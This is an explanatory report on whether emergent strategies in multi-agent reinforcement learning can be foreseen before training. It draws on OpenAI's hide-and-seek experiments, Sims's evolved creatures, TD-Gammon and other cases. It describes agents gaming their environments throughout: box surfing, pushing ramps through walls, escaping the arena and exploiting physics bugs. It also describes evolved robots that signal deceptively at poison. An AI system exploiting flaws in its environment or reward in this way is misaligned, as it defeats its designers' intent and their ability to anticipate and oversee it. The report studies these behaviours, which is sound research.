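# Can emergent strategies from autocurricula be anticipated before training?

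## What an autocurriculum is, and what it means to anticipate a strategy

An autocurriculum is a sequence of tasks that learning agents create for one another as they adapt. When one player finds a better way to play, the others face a harder game, and what they learn in response changes the game again. Researchers have used this effect since the 1990s to train programs to play backgammon, Go and StarCraft, because it supplies opponents of about the right strength without anyone having to build them. It also produces strategies that the designers did not ask for and sometimes did not expect. Whether they could have anticipated these strategies depends on what counts as anticipation, and just as much on what they can learn before a long training run by analysing the rules, searching the environment for exploits or running small trials.

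### Reward, policy and self-play

Reinforcement learning trains an agent (a program that acts) by trial and error. The designer sets a reward, a number that the environment returns as the agent acts, instead of showing the agent what to do. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. An episode is one complete run of the task.

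In a small game invented as an example, a wall with two doorways divides a room. A courier starts on the left and tries to get to the right. A guard starts on the right and tries to keep the courier out, which it can do by standing in the doorway the courier chooses. Neither sees the other. The guard makes thirty moves while the courier waits, and then the courier has just enough moves to walk to one doorway and through it. A loose crate sits on the guard's side. A player who walks into the crate pushes it one square, and the crate sticks if it enters a doorway. Moving the crate earns no reward in itself. If the courier gets through, it receives a reward of 1 and the guard receives −1; if it fails, the rewards are reversed.

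*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) gives the usual formal statement of the agent's aim, which is to maximise G = Σ γᵗRₜ, the sum of the rewards Rₜ over all time steps t, each weighted by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point forty moves from now counts for about 0.67 of a point today.

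*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes reinforcement learning as amplification. Learning strengthens actions that earned reward, even rare ones, and so brings out the most rewarding of the behaviours the agent already produces occasionally. A behaviour the agent never produces cannot be strengthened, however much reward it would earn.

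Self-play means training an agent against copies or past versions of itself, which is also how Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, characterise it. In the courier game one network could play both parts, with an input that tells it which part it has. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common procedure when the two sides have separate policies: one side's policy stays frozen while the other adapts to it, and then they swap. The alternative shows why people bother. A beginner that trains against a grandmaster never wins, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out, and so receives no reward to learn from. Against another beginner it wins often enough to improve. (Some authors use the term more loosely. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of applications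 outside game-playing, found many claims of self-play in work where no policy ever meets another version of itself.)

### Tasks that learners create for each other

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) coined the word "autocurriculum" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They define it as "a self-generated sequence of challenges" that arises when adaptive units adapt to each other. An adaptive unit is anything that evolves or learns, such as a species, a reinforcement-learning agent or a human society. A challenge is a change in how well the unit's current policy performs compared with the alternatives.

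Their motivating case is a lone player on a Go board who wants to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to line the edge with stones, and a player who has discovered this has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones in between produces Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The board is the same, but now someone else is learning too. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, applied the term to a simulated game of hide-and-seek.

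In the courier game, the sequence might start with an untrained courier that wanders and rarely reaches a doorway in time, so the guard wins whatever it does. Once the courier has learned to walk to the upper doorway, the guard has a reason to stand there. When the guard does, the courier has a reason to try the lower one. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation", in which each agent only pursues whatever currently brings the most reward and ends up in new situations because the most rewarding behavior keeps changing.

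They separate two things an agent has to learn in such a game. One is the strategic choice, such as whether to guard the upper or lower doorway. The other is what they call the implementation policy, the chain of elementary moves that carries out the choice. When an opponent changes its choice, the agent may need a different reply, which may require a chain of moves it has never put together.

Leibo and colleagues call a challenge to an adaptive unit exogenous if it comes from competition with other units at the same level, as when the guard faces a courier who has switched doorways, and endogenous if it comes from rivalry or poor coordination among the unit's own parts. Their main example of an endogenous challenge is a shared resource such as a fishery, where each member of the group gains by taking more but the group loses if everyone does. The group may find a remedy, such as punishing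 those who overfish, but each member would rather leave the punishing to others, which creates a new problem. Whether a challenge is exogenous or endogenous depends on where one draws the unit's boundary. If two guards shared the reward and got in each other's way, the challenge would be endogenous to the team.

Use of the term has widened a little since. Pantè and colleagues also apply "autocurriculum" to a setup in which a language model that can process video picks the agents' next task based on recordings of them. Their definition doesn't require the tasks to come from other learners. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) uses the term in its original sense, in which each agent's improvement pushes the others to adapt, and this report does the same.

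An autocurriculum can cycle without producing new skills. The guard could follow the courier to the lower doorway, the courier could go back to the upper one, and they could repeat this forever without either learning anything new. Leibo and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the same challenges keep returning and nothing rewards an innovation, by which they mean a new and repeatable ability. They add that forgetting can cause the same cycling in richer games, because an old strategy can return once an agent forgets how to beat it.

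Practitioners guard against this by continuing to train against old opponents. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past versions, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The 2026 work on net-carrying drones still lists forgetting among the well-known faults of self-play, and describes a refinement that draws past opponents from a pool and favours the harder ones.

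Researchers disagree about how far an autocurriculum can keep producing new strategies. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* holds that, in theory, only the environment's strategy space and the agents' capacity to learn limit the growth of innovation. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues are more sceptical of arms races alone. They argue that in two-player zero-sum games, play narrows as agents improve to a small set of strategies that beat each other in a cycle. A designer's list of expected strategies might be nearly complete if play narrows this way, but could hardly be so if innovation is as open-ended as the first paper holds.

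### Possible, pays, found, when

The guard could also push the crate into one doorway, where it sticks, and then stand in the other. The courier would never get through again. This would be an emergent strategy in the usual sense, a recognisable way of acting that training produced but the reward did not specify.

Asking whether the designer could have foreseen a strategy raises four questions: whether the rules allow it, whether it helps the agent against its current opponents, whether this learner will find it, and when. A designer can answer the first by reading the rules, or the simulator's code if the rules are defined there. The second is harder because the answer changes as the opponents learn. For example, blocking a doorway gains the guard nothing against the untrained courier, since the guard wins anyway. Whether the learner finds the strategy, and after how many episodes, depends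 on things outside the rules, such as the starting positions, how much the policy varies its actions, and how long the run lasts.

Suppose the designer correctly sees in advance that the rules allow the crate trick and that it beats any courier that can walk. She then asks whether it will appear in her run of five million episodes. From the usual starting position, the guard needs twelve moves in the right order to get the crate into a doorway. It has five actions (four directions and standing still), so a guard acting at random would produce one particular sequence with probability (1/5)¹², or about once in 244 million tries. She allows a factor of ten for detours that also work, which raises the rate to about once in 24 million. A guard that has already settled into walking straight to a doorway would do it even less often. She predicts that the strategy will not appear in this run and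 would need tens of millions of episodes if it appeared at all.

The guard is blocking doorways by episode 400,000. The environment shuffles the starting positions, and in a few episodes the crate begins right beside a doorway with the guard behind it, so a single push blocks the doorway. A guard acting at random makes that push one time in five. The reward makes the guard more likely to push, and it soon succeeds from two squares away, then from four, with each success making the next distance easier. Her arithmetic was correct for the starting position she considered, but she was wrong about whether this learner would find the strategy, and her estimate of when was off by a factor of fifty or more.

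It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that agents will use a strategy at once because it is possible and it wins. With a fixed starting position, a colleague who reasoned this way could have watched all five million episodes without seeing the crate move. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues make the general point that in a large world, a complex rewarding behaviour may take so long to occur by chance that the learner has nothing to learn from. Leibo and colleagues add that the problem grows exponentially worse when two or more agents must explore jointly.

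Their distinction between strategy and implementation helps explain why the questions can have different answers. A game-theoretic analysis of strategic choices mainly helps determine whether a strategy is advantageous. Whether the agent finds it depends mostly on implementation, that is, on whether training ever produces the necessary sequence of moves. Predicting when a strategy will appear can also involve predicting when it will disappear. Leibo and colleagues recount that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, rediscovered several standard sequences of human play during training and later dropped some of them, so someone who inspected only the finished program would not have known that it had ever played those.

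### Predicting a kind and predicting a case

Forecasts of emergent behaviour also differ in how specific they are. "The agents will exploit the physics" is a class prediction, while "the guard will wedge the crate in a doorway" is a specific prediction, which can be far harder to get right.

Suppose an environment contains fifty flaws, and training has a 5% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A designer who predicts that training will exploit some flaw is therefore very likely to be right, but one who names a particular flaw has only a 5% chance of being right. These figures are invented, and real flaws are unlikely to be independent, but a similar gap exists whenever there are many possible flaws and training is unlikely to find any given one.

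The class prediction is also easy to make because past cases support it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that competition in artificial-life systems has produced innovations that surprised the systems' creators by exploiting badly specified goals or errors in the environment. Anyone who has read that literature can give the same warning about a new environment without examining it.

The warning may still justify a budget for monitoring, or a decision to run the agents in isolation, but it doesn't identify which of the fifty flaws to fix. Most useful predictions are probably more specific than this warning, without identifying the exact flaw. For example, "The guard will use the crate for something other than cover" points to one object and a handful of rules, which a designer could check in an afternoon. A fair way to grade a prediction is therefore by how much it narrows the search for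 a repair.

### Hindsight and the standard of foreseeability

After the guard has wedged the crate, it seems obvious that the rule that crates stick in doorways would allow this strategy. It probably was not obvious before. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. In the classic 1975 experiment, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), students read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four outcomes. One group of twenty was not told how the war ended. Four other groups of twenty each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four groups read a falsehood.

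Students without the extra sentence gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%, although they were asked how likely it had been based on the passage. Fischhoff tested 24 outcomes across this and other stories. People who were told that an outcome had happened rated it more likely than people who were not told, in all 24 cases and by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Readers who believed the British had won, for example, gave more weight to the remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses. In another experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points too high.

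Later evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replication attempts, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a pooled effect of only 0.12. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a gap close to the original one, 60.66% in hindsight against 49.54% in foresight, but its participants could largely undo the shift when they were then asked for a foresight judgment. However, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that studies have found the bias in a wide variety of settings, that it affects fields including safety engineering, and that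 warning people about it has no discernible effect.

Hindsight bias seems to be real, though its strength varies a good deal with the task. An engineer who says "we should have seen that coming" may be right, but the feeling is poor evidence that the strategy could have been anticipated. A designer's feeling that nobody could have seen it coming is also poor evidence, since the designer would rather not have been careless.

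In this report, a strategy counts as anticipated only if someone recorded it before training, and as foreseeable only if a specific, practical procedure would have found it.

Forecasts need a dated record so that a third party can check what the designer said, whatever she now remembers. Writing forecasts down may not cure hindsight bias. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues of 351 people presenting research posters, in which registering a study's plan in advance had no relation to how expected the results seemed afterwards (r = −0.01). Baker and colleagues' report that the last two strategies in hide-and-seek surprised them is valuable testimony, but they published it after the run, so it is not a record made in advance of what they expected.

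The definition requires an "affordable" procedure because training the agents in full and watching them always works. If that counted, every strategy would be foreseeable and the term would be useless. The procedure must take clearly less compute and time than the run it is meant to inform, including the time people spend sifting its results. A search that returned the crate trick along with ten thousand harmless oddities would hardly qualify. The procedure must also be "named" to rule out a subtler form of hindsight. A designer must have been able to choose it without knowing the answer, because anyone who has already seen the crate in the doorway can think of a test that would have produced that result.

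A strategy can meet one of the two standards without meeting the other. The designer in the example could have moved the crate to a few random positions and trained a guard for an afternoon, so the strategy was foreseeable whether or not anybody did this. She had also written the strategy down, so she anticipated it as a possibility, but her forecast of its timing was badly wrong.

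## Hide-and-seek: what the designers expected and what the agents did

Hide-and-seek is a good case for testing what designers can foresee because its designers published several of their expectations along with the results. Baker and his co-authors built the game at OpenAI in 2019 to find out whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools.

### The game

In Baker and colleagues' game, one to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers. An episode lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96 steps (40%), and the hiders use this preparation phase to run away or rearrange the surroundings. No agent receives a reward during this phase. After it, every hider receives 1 if the whole team is hidden and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite.

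The world runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine, which is a program that computes how bodies move and collide. It contains three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated, and two movable ramps. Its fixed walls and rooms are generated at random. Each agent is a sphere with three kinds of action, which it can combine in one step:

- Move applies a horizontal force to the agent and turns it.
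- Grab ties the nearest object to the agent for as long as the agent keeps grabbing.
- Lock fixes an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it.

An agent can grab or lock only objects that are close and in front of it. It observes anything unobstructed within a 135-degree cone ahead of it, and 30 range sensors measure distances in every direction.

Nothing in the reward depends directly on boxes or ramps. After an early surprise, the designers added its only other term, a penalty of −10 for an agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square.

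### Six phases

At first the hiders run away clumsily and the seekers chase them. After about 25 million episodes the hiders begin to build forts: they push boxes together or against walls, lock them and stay inside. The seekers need another 75 million episodes to find an answer, which is to drag a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in. The hiders reply within 10 million more. During the preparation phase they now haul the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before they build. (These counts are approximate. Baker and colleagues also give 132.3 million episodes, instead of 110 million, as the point at which their default model reached ramp defence.)

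No new strategy appears for roughly 270 million episodes after that. Then, at about 380 million episodes, the seekers start to take a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the floor to the fort. The designers called this box surfing. After 458 million episodes, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the hiders respond by locking every box before they build. This defence is incomplete, and the hiders' reward keeps falling, probably because a team of one or two often runs out of time to lock everything.

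The long pause would have misled a team that relied on watching the agents play. If the team had stopped training at 300 million episodes, more than twice as many as ramp defence had needed, it would have reported four strategies and concluded that the agents would find no more.

### What the designers had expected

Quanta Magazine reports that the OpenAI team had predicted hiding, chasing and building forts, and that none of the first four strategies surprised them. Their lack of surprise at ramp use doesn't show that they had predicted it, but they had put two ramps and a lock action into the game and presumably had some use for them in mind.

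Baker and colleagues write that they had believed ramp defence would be the last stage. They overlooked the fact that an agent can still climb a locked ramp and that seekers can move boxes too, though their belief was reasonable on its face because the ramps looked like the seekers' only tool. Bowen Baker said of box surfing in Quanta Magazine, "We were not expecting that to happen". OpenAI went a little further in its announcement, admitting that the team "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies. So the designers were wrong about whether the rules allowed the behaviour at all, which might seem the easiest of the four questions for the people who wrote the rules.

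The food-protection variant is a clearer example of a failed forecast because the designers had a particular strategy in mind. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets over a central square two thirds the size of the arena. When a seeker collects a pellet, the seekers gain 3 points and the hiders lose 3. Three hiders with seven elongated boxes face two seekers. Only the hiders can move during the first 100 of the 200 steps, and they cannot move during the last 60, so whatever they build has to protect the food without further adjustment.

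The designers expected a large fort that would cover as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance, then quickly brought up a box without blocking its teammates' way out. The hiders used two elongated boxes to secure the trap. The designers called this "completely surprising to us".

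The rules stopped the seekers from acting during the preparation phase but let them leave the floor. Simple geometry would also have given a designer reason to doubt the large fort. In another variant, hiders with eight elongated boxes learned to enclose a central square with sides a fifth as long as the arena's, but not one with sides a quarter as long. The food square has more than three times the perimeter of the square they enclosed, and the hiders there had only seven boxes. If the boxes and arenas were similar in size, seven boxes could have protected only part of the food, whereas two were enough to close off a corner. Comparing these lengths might not have led the designer to think of the corner, though.

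The timing of the trap would have been even harder to predict. Hiders lost 1 point if they came too close to the wall after the preparation phase, and with this penalty the trap emerged after about 70 billion samples of experience. It took half as many samples when the designers removed the penalty and twice as many when they applied it throughout the episode. The agents arrived at much the same strategy each time, but this minor detail of the reward changed the timing by a factor of four.

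### Could an audit have found box surfing?

Baker and colleagues explain that box surfing follows from two rules. An agent can apply a force to itself whether or not it is touching the ground, and a box it has grabbed moves with it. An agent that stands on a box and grabs it can therefore move itself and the box together.

A person on a crate cannot do this, because she has only the crate to push against. If her feet push the crate backwards with a force f, the crate pushes her forwards with the same force. The two cancel, and without help from the floor the pair goes nowhere. In the simulator, the force on the agent has no counterpart acting on anything else. Let F be that force, m the agent's mass, M the box's mass and R the friction between box and floor. Since the grab ties agent and box together, they accelerate at

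a = (F − R) / (m + M)

and they move whenever F is greater than R. Agents on the ground can drag boxes about, so F is evidently large enough to overcome the friction of a box by itself. A rider's weight adds to that friction, and only the simulator's settings would reveal by how much.

There is a further condition that is easy to miss. An agent can grab only what is in front of it, and someone who read that rule would probably conclude that a box underfoot was out of reach. The simulator evidently permitted it. For this reason it is safer to run the case than to reason from a description of the rules. In invented but ordinary-looking code, one line is enough:

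`assert box_travel(start="agent on box", actions=["grab", "push"], steps=20) < 0.01`

This test places an agent on a box, has it grab the box and push for twenty steps, and fails if the box moves more than a centimetre. It needs no training and would finish almost at once.

It is less clear whether anyone would have thought to write it, though some game programmers would have. Valve Developer Community's *Creating simple pickup*, a short tutorial for the Source game engine, includes a check with the comment "can't pick up what you're standing on". The page is undated, but the engine version it covers came out in 2007. In a thread for users of the Unreal engine, *Picking up an object you’re standing on*, developers describe characters that fly while holding the object beneath them, and one developer fixes this with a check at the character's feet. A poster in a similar Unity thread, *I need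 half life 2 like prop pickup system*, mentions "prop-flying" as a known feature of Source games. Forum posts are weak evidence, but they suggest that the flaw is familiar to people who program characters to pick things up. A reviewer with that background might well have asked about it, but nothing indicates that OpenAI's team had one.

Box surfing counts as foreseeable, though, only if a routine chosen without knowledge of the answer would have led to the same line of code. Suppose a designer lists three actions (push, grab and lock), four kinds of target (box, ramp, wall and another agent) and three positions (beside the agent, beneath it and on top of it). She runs all 36 combinations and looks for movement that a person could not produce or she had not meant to allow. The least obvious item on the list is "beneath", but the designers had supplied ramps to let agents get on top of things,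 so they had already planned for situations like an agent standing on a box. The same list includes a hider pushing a seeker who cannot move, which is how the trap in the food-protection game begins.

A designer could probably have shown in an afternoon that box surfing was possible, but she would have needed a second test to show that it was useful. While the ramps are free, a seeker does better to drag one to the fort. Riding a box becomes worthwhile only after the hiders have locked the ramps far away, so she would have had to test the move against the defence that she expected to end the game. She still could not have predicted from either test that the strategy would take 380 million episodes to appear.

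### The other exploits

The agents had already escaped from the arena before box surfing appeared. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, reports that the earliest builds of the game had no boundary. Hiders used their head start to pick up a movable wall and run backwards indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so the seekers always lost. The designers then enclosed the play area and added the penalty for leaving it. However, according to a summary of OpenAI's announcement by Packt Hub, a technology news site, hiders without the penalty learned "in rare cases" to take a box and run endlessly. The two accounts may describe different builds.

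Two more exploits involve the ramps. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at an angle that sent it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to the way MuJoCo handles contact between bodies. OpenAI reported in a September 2019 post, reproduced by The Sociable, that seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upwards. OpenAI did not publish episode counts for either exploit.

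After agents escaped the arena, the team had good reason to predict that they would find more exploits, but that general prediction would not have led anyone to examine the grab action.

### Grading the surprises

The table applies the four questions to each surprise. The entries on whether a designer could have known, and on when the behaviour became advantageous, are judgments based on the rules.

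| Surprise | Could a designer have known it was possible? | When did it begin to pay? | When did training find it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running off with a box or wall | Yes, by noticing that the arena had no edge | At once | In early builds | Legitimate under the rules of the time |
| Trapping the seekers (food-protection game) | Yes, by pushing a seeker who cannot move | At once | After about 70 billion samples | Legitimate |
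| Box surfing | Yes, by one short test | After hiders locked the ramps away | After about 380 million episodes | Simulator flaw |
| Locking every box | Yes, from the rules alone | After seekers learned to surf | After about 458 million episodes | Legitimate reply to a flaw |
| Pushing ramps through the wall | Only by trying many angles | After seekers learned to use ramps | Unpublished | Simulator flaw |
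| Launching off ramps | Only by trying many angles | After hiders learned to build forts | Unpublished | Simulator flaw |

A designer could have predicted four of the six strategies by reading the rules carefully or running a simple test. The other two, both ramp tricks, depend on exact angles, and a designer working from a list of 36 combinations would most likely have missed them. To find them before training, the designer would have needed an automatic search over angles and speeds.

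Nobody had a reason to predict that hiders would lock every box, because doing so gains them little until seekers can ride the boxes, or "surf". The rules clearly allowed it, since hiders had been locking boxes since their first forts. A designer who knew about surfing would have guessed almost immediately that hiders would respond this way. Missing one strategy therefore led to two failed forecasts, and the same can happen in any autocurriculum where later strategies respond to earlier ones.

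No one appears to have recorded a forecast of when any of these behaviours would arise, and the timing depends heavily on the learner. *AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents built on a pretrained model, which act by writing short programs and keep written notes between rounds of five games. They built a shelter by round 4 (20 games) and used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (50 games). The 2019 agents needed about 25 million and 100 million episodes, respectively. *AgentGarten* warns against using these figures to compare efficiency, because the 2019 agents began with random networks and had to learn even how objects move. The pretrained model may also have seen descriptions of the 2019 experiment in its training data. Still, a designer who used the original run to predict the new agents' timing would have been wrong by a factor of about a million.

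The line between flaws and legitimate strategies is less firm than the table suggests. Baker and colleagues reasonably count box surfing both among the six strategies that show how far competition can drive learning and among the ways agents exploited inaccuracies in the environment's design. Dharna and colleagues' general explanation for such cases is that designers assume an agent will approach a task much as a person would, and so leave some constraints unstated. Box surfing fits this explanation because people know they cannot drive a box by standing on it.

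If the designers had stated that constraint, so that agents could push only with their feet on the floor, surfing would have been impossible. The hiders would have had little reason to lock every box, and the game might well have ended with ramp defence, as the designers believed it would. Their forecast may have been right about the game they meant to build. The food-protection game weakens the argument for putting most of the effort into the simulator, because the hiders there relied on no error in the physics and still surprised the same team just as much. Better physics would have removed half of the surprises in the table and perhaps one more that followed from them.

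### A forecast that nobody seems to have tested

Baker and colleagues also wrote that the strategy space of the standard game is bounded and predicted that play would likely not go beyond the six modes they had seen. Unlike their belief about ramp defence, this prediction appeared in print before any later run could test it.

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing whether anything follows surf defence. In *SRL*, they built a system for large-scale reinforcement learning and tried it on hide-and-seek, where they report reaching the same solution as OpenAI up to five times faster. However, the last stage they list is hiders locking the ramps, which comes before surfing, so their account cannot show whether anything follows surf defence.

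Other reruns were not suited to the question. *AutoDIME* (2022) and *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) both used a simplified version with a single room, which had produced only four phases in the original work and did so again. *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) used an environment that resets as soon as an agent performs the next strategy on a known list, so a strategy that is not on the list has little chance to emerge. The pretrained agents of *AgentGarten* played one against one, and the hider finished its turn before the seeker began. In May 2024, a user asked on the site where OpenAI released its code whether anyone could reproduce the training, and the question was still listed as open when the site was last recorded.

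Testing the forecast requires a definition of "mode". Launching off ramps is a recognisable way of acting, but it is not among the six. If agents did this in the standard game, the forecast was already wrong when it was published, unless a mode has to dominate a stretch of training as the six phases did.

The run would also have to be long. Since 270 million episodes separated ramp defence from surfing, it seems fair to allow at least as many again after surf defence, for a total of about 730 million. OpenAI's default model took 34 hours to play 132.3 million episodes, so the test would take about eight days at that speed, or less than two if the fivefold gain that Mei and colleagues report held throughout. That is expensive, but a group with a large computing cluster could do it.

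## Other reported surprises from competing agents, and how cases get reported

One game at one laboratory is little evidence of how often competing agents surprise the people who train them. Researchers have reported similar surprises since the early 1990s, well before deep learning. A surprise may come from a flaw in the simulator, a good strategy that experts had overlooked, or a strategy that works only because of what the opponents have already learned. All three occur in autocurricula, but only the third requires an autocurriculum.

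### Flaws in the simulator

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of simulated blocks. His program scored each creature, kept the best and filled the population with altered copies of them, so the bodies and the networks controlling them changed together over many generations. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* lists the tasks as swimming, walking, jumping, following and competing for a green cube. It also points to a reel of outtakes with "unexpected methods of cheating".

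*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from people who evolve programs and simulated organisms, and describes two cheats that evolved in Sims's simulator. The simulator computed motion in steps, using a simple method whose errors built up when something moved fast. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts, and the errors gave them extra energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some jumpers knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

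None of these creatures had an opponent. Neither did the program that a team in Freiburg evolved to play the Atari game Q\*bert, which found an unknown bug and raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. A flaw of this kind is in the code regardless of how many agents exploit it. Opponents can affect when it becomes worth exploiting, as the hiders did with box surfing when they locked the ramps away, but they don't create it. A designer can therefore look for such flaws with a single agent, or without running any.

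Sims wrote that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy. He was right, presumably from experience, but he predicted only a general kind of exploit, and nobody could have used that to identify the corners of the body parts in advance. Using an existing physics engine may not help much either. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's work with off-the-shelf engines and found deficiencies in those too.

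### Good strategies that experts had overlooked

TD-Gammon was a neural network that learned backgammon in the early 1990s by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) recounts how the program changed the way people open the game. For about 30 years, nearly every expert who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This play, called slotting, risks a hit for the chance of a strong position. TD-Gammon preferred to split its two back checkers by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point.

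In 1992 Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published a TD-Gammon rollout that favoured the split. In a rollout, a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls and compares the results. A few top players tried the split and won tournaments, and by 1995 it had almost entirely replaced slotting in serious play.

The experts all knew that the split was legal, but they misjudged which play was better. The rules determine which play is better when both sides play well, whether or not anyone is learning. The split was already the better play before TD-Gammon learned, through self-play, to evaluate positions accurately.

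Rollouts by an existing program might have corrected the experts without training a new agent. Tesauro writes that experts trusted rollouts in most ordinary positions, even from programs of intermediate strength, and that one move took several hours of computing. Testing two candidate plays for each of three opening rolls would therefore have taken little computing, and a designer could have chosen that test without knowing the answer. It is unclear whether a weaker program would also have favoured the split. If it would have, the change in opening play was foreseeable in the sense used here, though nobody seems to have foreseen it.

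Tesauro reports no forecast about openings, but he was surprised that a network with no built-in knowledge of backgammon learned much at all. With 40 hidden units and 200,000 games of self-play, it reached a strong intermediate level. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair later got competitive play from self-play with simple hill-climbing and no reinforcement learning. This suggests backgammon suits self-play unusually well, and that a forecast of success would have depended less on the learning method than one might think.

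Researchers can use the word "surprising" loosely, as work on Capture the Flag shows. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a population of 30 agents trained on a version of the video game Quake III. Two teams try to steal each other's flag on a randomly generated map, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents received only the screen image and the game's points. Even after twelve hours of practice against one pair of agents, two professional games testers won only a quarter of their games.

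Jaderberg and colleagues chart how often three tactics occur over training: waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear, following a teammate who carries the flag, and defending one's own base. They describe the first as well known from human play, and anyone who had played the game for an evening could probably have named the other two. In their conclusion they refer to "complex and surprising" behaviour, but the surprise seems to be that a program learned these tactics from pixels.

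A list of human tactics would have been a good forecast of what was possible and useful, but a poor guide to which agents would use the tactics and when. Waiting in the enemy base appeared only in agents whose networks worked on two timescales, one fast and one slow. Following a teammate became very common midway through the 450,000 training games and then mostly disappeared. Home defence grew more common again towards the end, as the agents came to penalise enemy captures more heavily. (Each agent's internal reward was itself evolving, so even the designers could not have read it off in advance.)

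### Strategies that pay only against particular opponents

The clearest example comes from experiments by Sara Mitri and her co-workers, retold by Lehman and colleagues, in which small robots with blue lights had to find food and avoid poison. The food and the poison were both red lights that a robot could tell apart only from close by. Some populations evolved to treat a blue light as a sign of food. Competing robots then evolved to shine their blue lights when they were at the poison. This gains a robot nothing until others have learned to follow blue, so nobody could have found the strategy by studying a lone robot.

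The experimenters had expected competing robots to keep their lights off. Some instead turned their lights on at the food and then drove behind it, where the others could not see the light.

Sims's contest over the cube produced a mixture. Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and had eight simulated seconds to take control of it. If d₁ and d₂ are their final distances from the cube, the first creature scored

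f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

and the second scored 2 − f₁. A creature could gain by coming closer or by keeping its opponent away. With both at distance 1, for instance, each scores 1, but a creature that shoves its opponent out to distance 3 scores 1.5 without coming any closer itself. Evolution duly produced creatures that pushed the opponent away, creatures that moved the cube and followed it, and creatures that covered it up. Someone who had studied the formula could have listed most of these beforehand, though hardly the bodies that carried them out.

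The counter-strategies would have been harder to list in advance. Some exploited a specific weakness in the opponent and stopped working within a few generations, after a minor change in the opponent. Others worked until the opposing population evolved something new. In at least one run, one population never evolved an effective counter-strategy.

Sims did anticipate one strategy. A tall creature could win by falling onto the cube, so he made taller creatures start further back and let each body settle under gravity before the contest. He probably had his walking experiments in mind, where creatures he scored on speed grew tall and toppled over, as Lehman and colleagues describe. A safeguard in the code is nearly as good evidence of anticipation as a written forecast, because it has to exist before the run it protects. The safeguard did not eliminate the strategy, and some creatures still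 fell forward and reached out to land on the cube.

Two decades later, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, used reinforcement learning to train agents to control simulated bodies in four one-on-one contests, including sumo wrestling and a penalty shoot-out. Agents usually gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a defeat. For roughly the first 10 to 15% of training, they also received a reward for basics such as standing and moving, and this reward gradually fell to zero.

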